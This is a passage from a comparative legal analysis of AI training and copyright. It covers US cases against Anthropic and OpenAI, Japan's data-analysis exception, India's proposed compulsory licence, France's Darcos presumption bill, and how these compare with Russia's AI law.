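Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup considered the company's copies separately, as the structure of the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) shows. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright* summarises the results:

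| What Anthropic did | Was it fair use? |
|---|---|
| Trained language models on books | Yes |
| Bought printed books, scanned them and discarded the originals | Yes |
| Kept pirated books in a central library | No |

By this reasoning, a developer could buy a newspaper, scan the merger article and train on it, but could not safely build a permanent library from a pirate archive, even if it planned to train on the files. Russia's March draft might have let a developer argue that it could do so with works already available to the public.

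Alsup also rejected the authors' claim that they had lost potential income from training licences, because he did not think the law entitled them to that market. Two days later Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, took a different view of the harm in a case against Meta. He ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced the necessary evidence, but wrote that AI output could flood the market for human work and that this would often defeat a fair use defence.

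Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026). Several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

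At the mid-November exchange rate, $3,000 was about 248,000 roubles, almost 25 times the old Russian minimum of 10,000 roubles per work. But the money was for pirated copies, so it does not set a price for training on lawfully obtained text. The settlement covered only books that met conditions such as timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Russia has no comparable register, so a Russian court or collecting society would find it harder to list the eligible works.

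In exchange, Anthropic obtained a release from claims over its past use of the listed books. The published accounts of Russia's August proposal for a one-off payment mention no such release.

#### The New York Times case

Alsup's ruling does not bind other courts, and the settlement sets no precedent. News publishers are waiting for a decision in another case, which The New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023. Several other news organisations are bringing related claims. They assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

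Statutory damages in the United States usually start at $750 per infringed work, so the minimum would be $8.1 billion if every one of those works qualified and the court counted each separately. US law treats a compilation as one work, so the total could be far lower.

OpenAI and Microsoft have asked the judge to rule in their favour without a trial. The publishers opposed this in a brief on 23 October. They argued that neither training on articles nor fetching them for chatbot answers is fair use, and that putting an article online does not imply a licence to copy it, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The Russian music industry made a similar point about consent in August.

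The US government supports the developers. It told the judge in a brief that training on copyrighted text should not expose them to broad liability, as Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports. OpenAI published an excerpt from this brief on 30 October, along with 19 others that favour its position. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, offered a brief supporting neither side. It thinks training was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Szpunar made a similar distinction a few days later.

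The case was still awaiting a ruling in November. Newspapers may have a better argument about lost licence fees than the authors in Bartz, because they can point to licences they have sold. The Times agreed in 2025 to license its articles to Amazon for uses that include training. But if OpenAI wins, publishers may have little left to sell except fresh articles, paywalled archives and permission to display text in answers.

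Publishers suing in American courts must show that a developer copied their articles, but they can demand the developer's documents and data before trial. A Moscow newspaper has no equally powerful way to find out what is in Sber's dataset.

### Japan: a broad exception with a narrow limit

Japan made training largely free before chatbots became popular. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a work "in any way" and to the extent necessary if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. It lists data analysis as an example. A developer that copies the merger article to train a model to predict the next token is not reading it for its reporting, so the copying normally qualifies.

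The Japanese rule covers commercial developers, models of any size and companies that only compile datasets. It requires no payment and gives rightsholders no express opt-out. It also does not require a lawfully obtained copy, although under official guidance developers should avoid sites they know to host pirated material.

Japan's exception does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice" the copyright owner's interests, given the nature or purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use. In 2024 the country's Agency for Cultural Affairs published guidance on how this applies to AI. Its clearest example is a database that the owner sells for data analysis. A developer that copies the database to avoid paying deprives the owner of the market it was created for.

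Under the guidance, a publisher's statement that it does not want its articles used for training is not enough to remove the exception. But if the publisher blocks AI crawlers in robots.txt and there are signs that it will sell its articles as a database for analysis, a developer that gets around the block may lose the exception. Newspapers therefore have some reason to create a paid product before asking a court to protect the market for it. The Big Data Association's suggestion that Russian publishers can still sell high-quality datasets would be more convincing if Russia had a similar rule.

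A developer may also lose the exception if it trains a model specifically to reproduce an author's expression, because people would then enjoy the work through the model. The guidance does not bind courts, so these limits remain uncertain.

Japan has one of the world's broadest copyright exceptions for AI training, but it still has to decide how much of a news article a chatbot may retell. Japanese newspapers have sued mainly over the answers AI services give. Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi sued the AI search service Perplexity in August 2025 for copying their articles and using them in its responses.

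### India: payment without a right to refuse

In a December 2025 working paper, a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access. Authors could not refuse, but developers would pay them royalties once the resulting system earned money.

The proposed process has these steps:

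1. A developer trains on lawfully accessed works without asking their owners.
2. When it starts to earn money from the model, it pays a percentage of its revenue to a central non-profit collecting body.
3. A committee appointed by the government sets the rate, which the parties can challenge in court.
4. The collecting body passes the money to rights holders, including those who are not members of the organisations behind it.

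If the committee set the rate at a hypothetical 1 percent, a developer with 10 billion rupees in relevant revenue would owe 100 million rupees, however many newspapers it trained on. A start-up with no revenue would owe nothing. Charging a share of revenue avoids the AI Alliance's objection that developers cannot trace how each work influenced a model, but the collecting body would have the harder task of dividing the money.

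The committee rejected an opt-out partly because small creators may not know how to use one, and because opting out does little about copies developers already have. Both are good criticisms of the Russian opt-out too. But a compulsory licence weakens the best-known newspapers most, because without it they could refuse permission and bargain for more than the official rate. Even under the licence, they could still keep articles behind a paywall and charge for access.

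The Indian industry association Nasscom disagreed with the committee and preferred a text and data mining exception with an opt-out. Its members would avoid the royalty under that model, as the AI Alliance's members would under the Alliance's August proposal.

The Russian Codification Council's draft would use a similar collecting system, but with a right to refuse and no charge for past training, whereas India's committee wanted developers already earning money from trained models to pay.

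### France: a presumption that the developer used the work

France applies the EU's mining exception, so its parliament cannot simply replace the opt-out with a duty to obtain licences. A bill by Senator Laure Darcos and her colleagues instead addresses the problem of proof, which is a major difficulty for Russian newspapers.

The bill would work like this in a civil lawsuit:

1. The rights holder presents an indication that makes it plausible that an AI provider used the work. The indication can concern how the provider developed or deployed its system, or what the system produced.
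2. The court presumes that the provider used the work.
3. The provider can try to prove that it did not.
4. If it fails, the court still has to decide whether the use was unlawful.

If a chatbot repeated three paragraphs of the merger article word for word, that would probably be enough for the first step. Maurel also suggests accepting evidence that a developer used a pirate library containing the work. He would even accept output in an author's style, which is much weaker evidence because a model can learn a style from imitators or reviews.

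The last step keeps the presumption from becoming a general ban on free training. The Conseil d'État, which advises the French state on draft laws, stressed that the bill presumes use and not infringement. A developer could accept that it had trained on the article and still argue that the mining exception covered the training. The Conseil d'État found no conflict with EU law or the French constitution.

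Developers object that they cannot prove they didn't use a particular work when their training data contains billions of files. *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion article in Journal du Net, calls the required proof impossible and predicts more lawsuits and harm to French AI. As in Russia, the objection is more convincing when it comes from companies that adapted someone else's model. Maurel thinks the bill would encourage developers to document their sources and sign licences.

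He has some reason to want stronger incentives, because he found only a few licences between AI companies and French rights holders, mainly with the press. OpenAI signed one with Le Monde in March 2024, and the French developer Mistral signed one with Agence France-Presse in January 2025. The opt-out has not created a broad licensing market, although publishers cannot easily tell whether the law or their own bargaining position is the reason.

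Jensen (2026), in *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, recommends a narrower presumption. Commercial AI systems would be presumed to have used protected material only if their providers failed to meet transparency rules, so developers could avoid the presumption by complying. To adopt this approach, Russia would first have to introduce transparency rules for training data.

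The French bill has wide but not universal support. The Senate passed it unanimously in April 2026, and the National Assembly's culture committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). The centrist EPR group had already tried to slow the bill down, and the far-right National Rally then filed further amendments (Burnod, 2026, *PPL Darcos*). The Assembly ran out of time to examine the bill on 19 November (Journal du Net, 2026, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*).

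### The five approaches and Russia's AI law

Of the six, only Russia makes free training depend on who controls the developer. The others may help domestic companies in other ways, but foreign companies can rely on the same copyright rule. The table gives the general position on training, and the Indian row describes the proposal.

| | Is permission needed? | Can the owner refuse? | Is payment due? | Who must prove use? | Are domestic developers favoured? |
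|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No, unless the owner has opted out | Yes, by an express reservation | No | Usually the owner | No |
| United States | Not if training is fair use | No formal opt-out; the owner can restrict access or sue | Not if training is fair use | The owner, with access to the developer's documents | No |
| Japan | No, unless the use unreasonably harms the owner | Only indirectly, for instance by blocking crawlers and selling a database | No | Usually the owner | No |
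| India | No | No, except by withholding access | Yes, as a share of revenue | Use of each work does not determine the total owed | No |
| France | As in the EU | As in the EU | No | The owner now; under the bill, the developer must disprove plausible use | No |
| Russia's AI law, from March 2027 | No, for sovereign and national models that meet the conditions | Yes, by technical means, but not if the developer has a lawful copy | No | Usually the owner | Yes |
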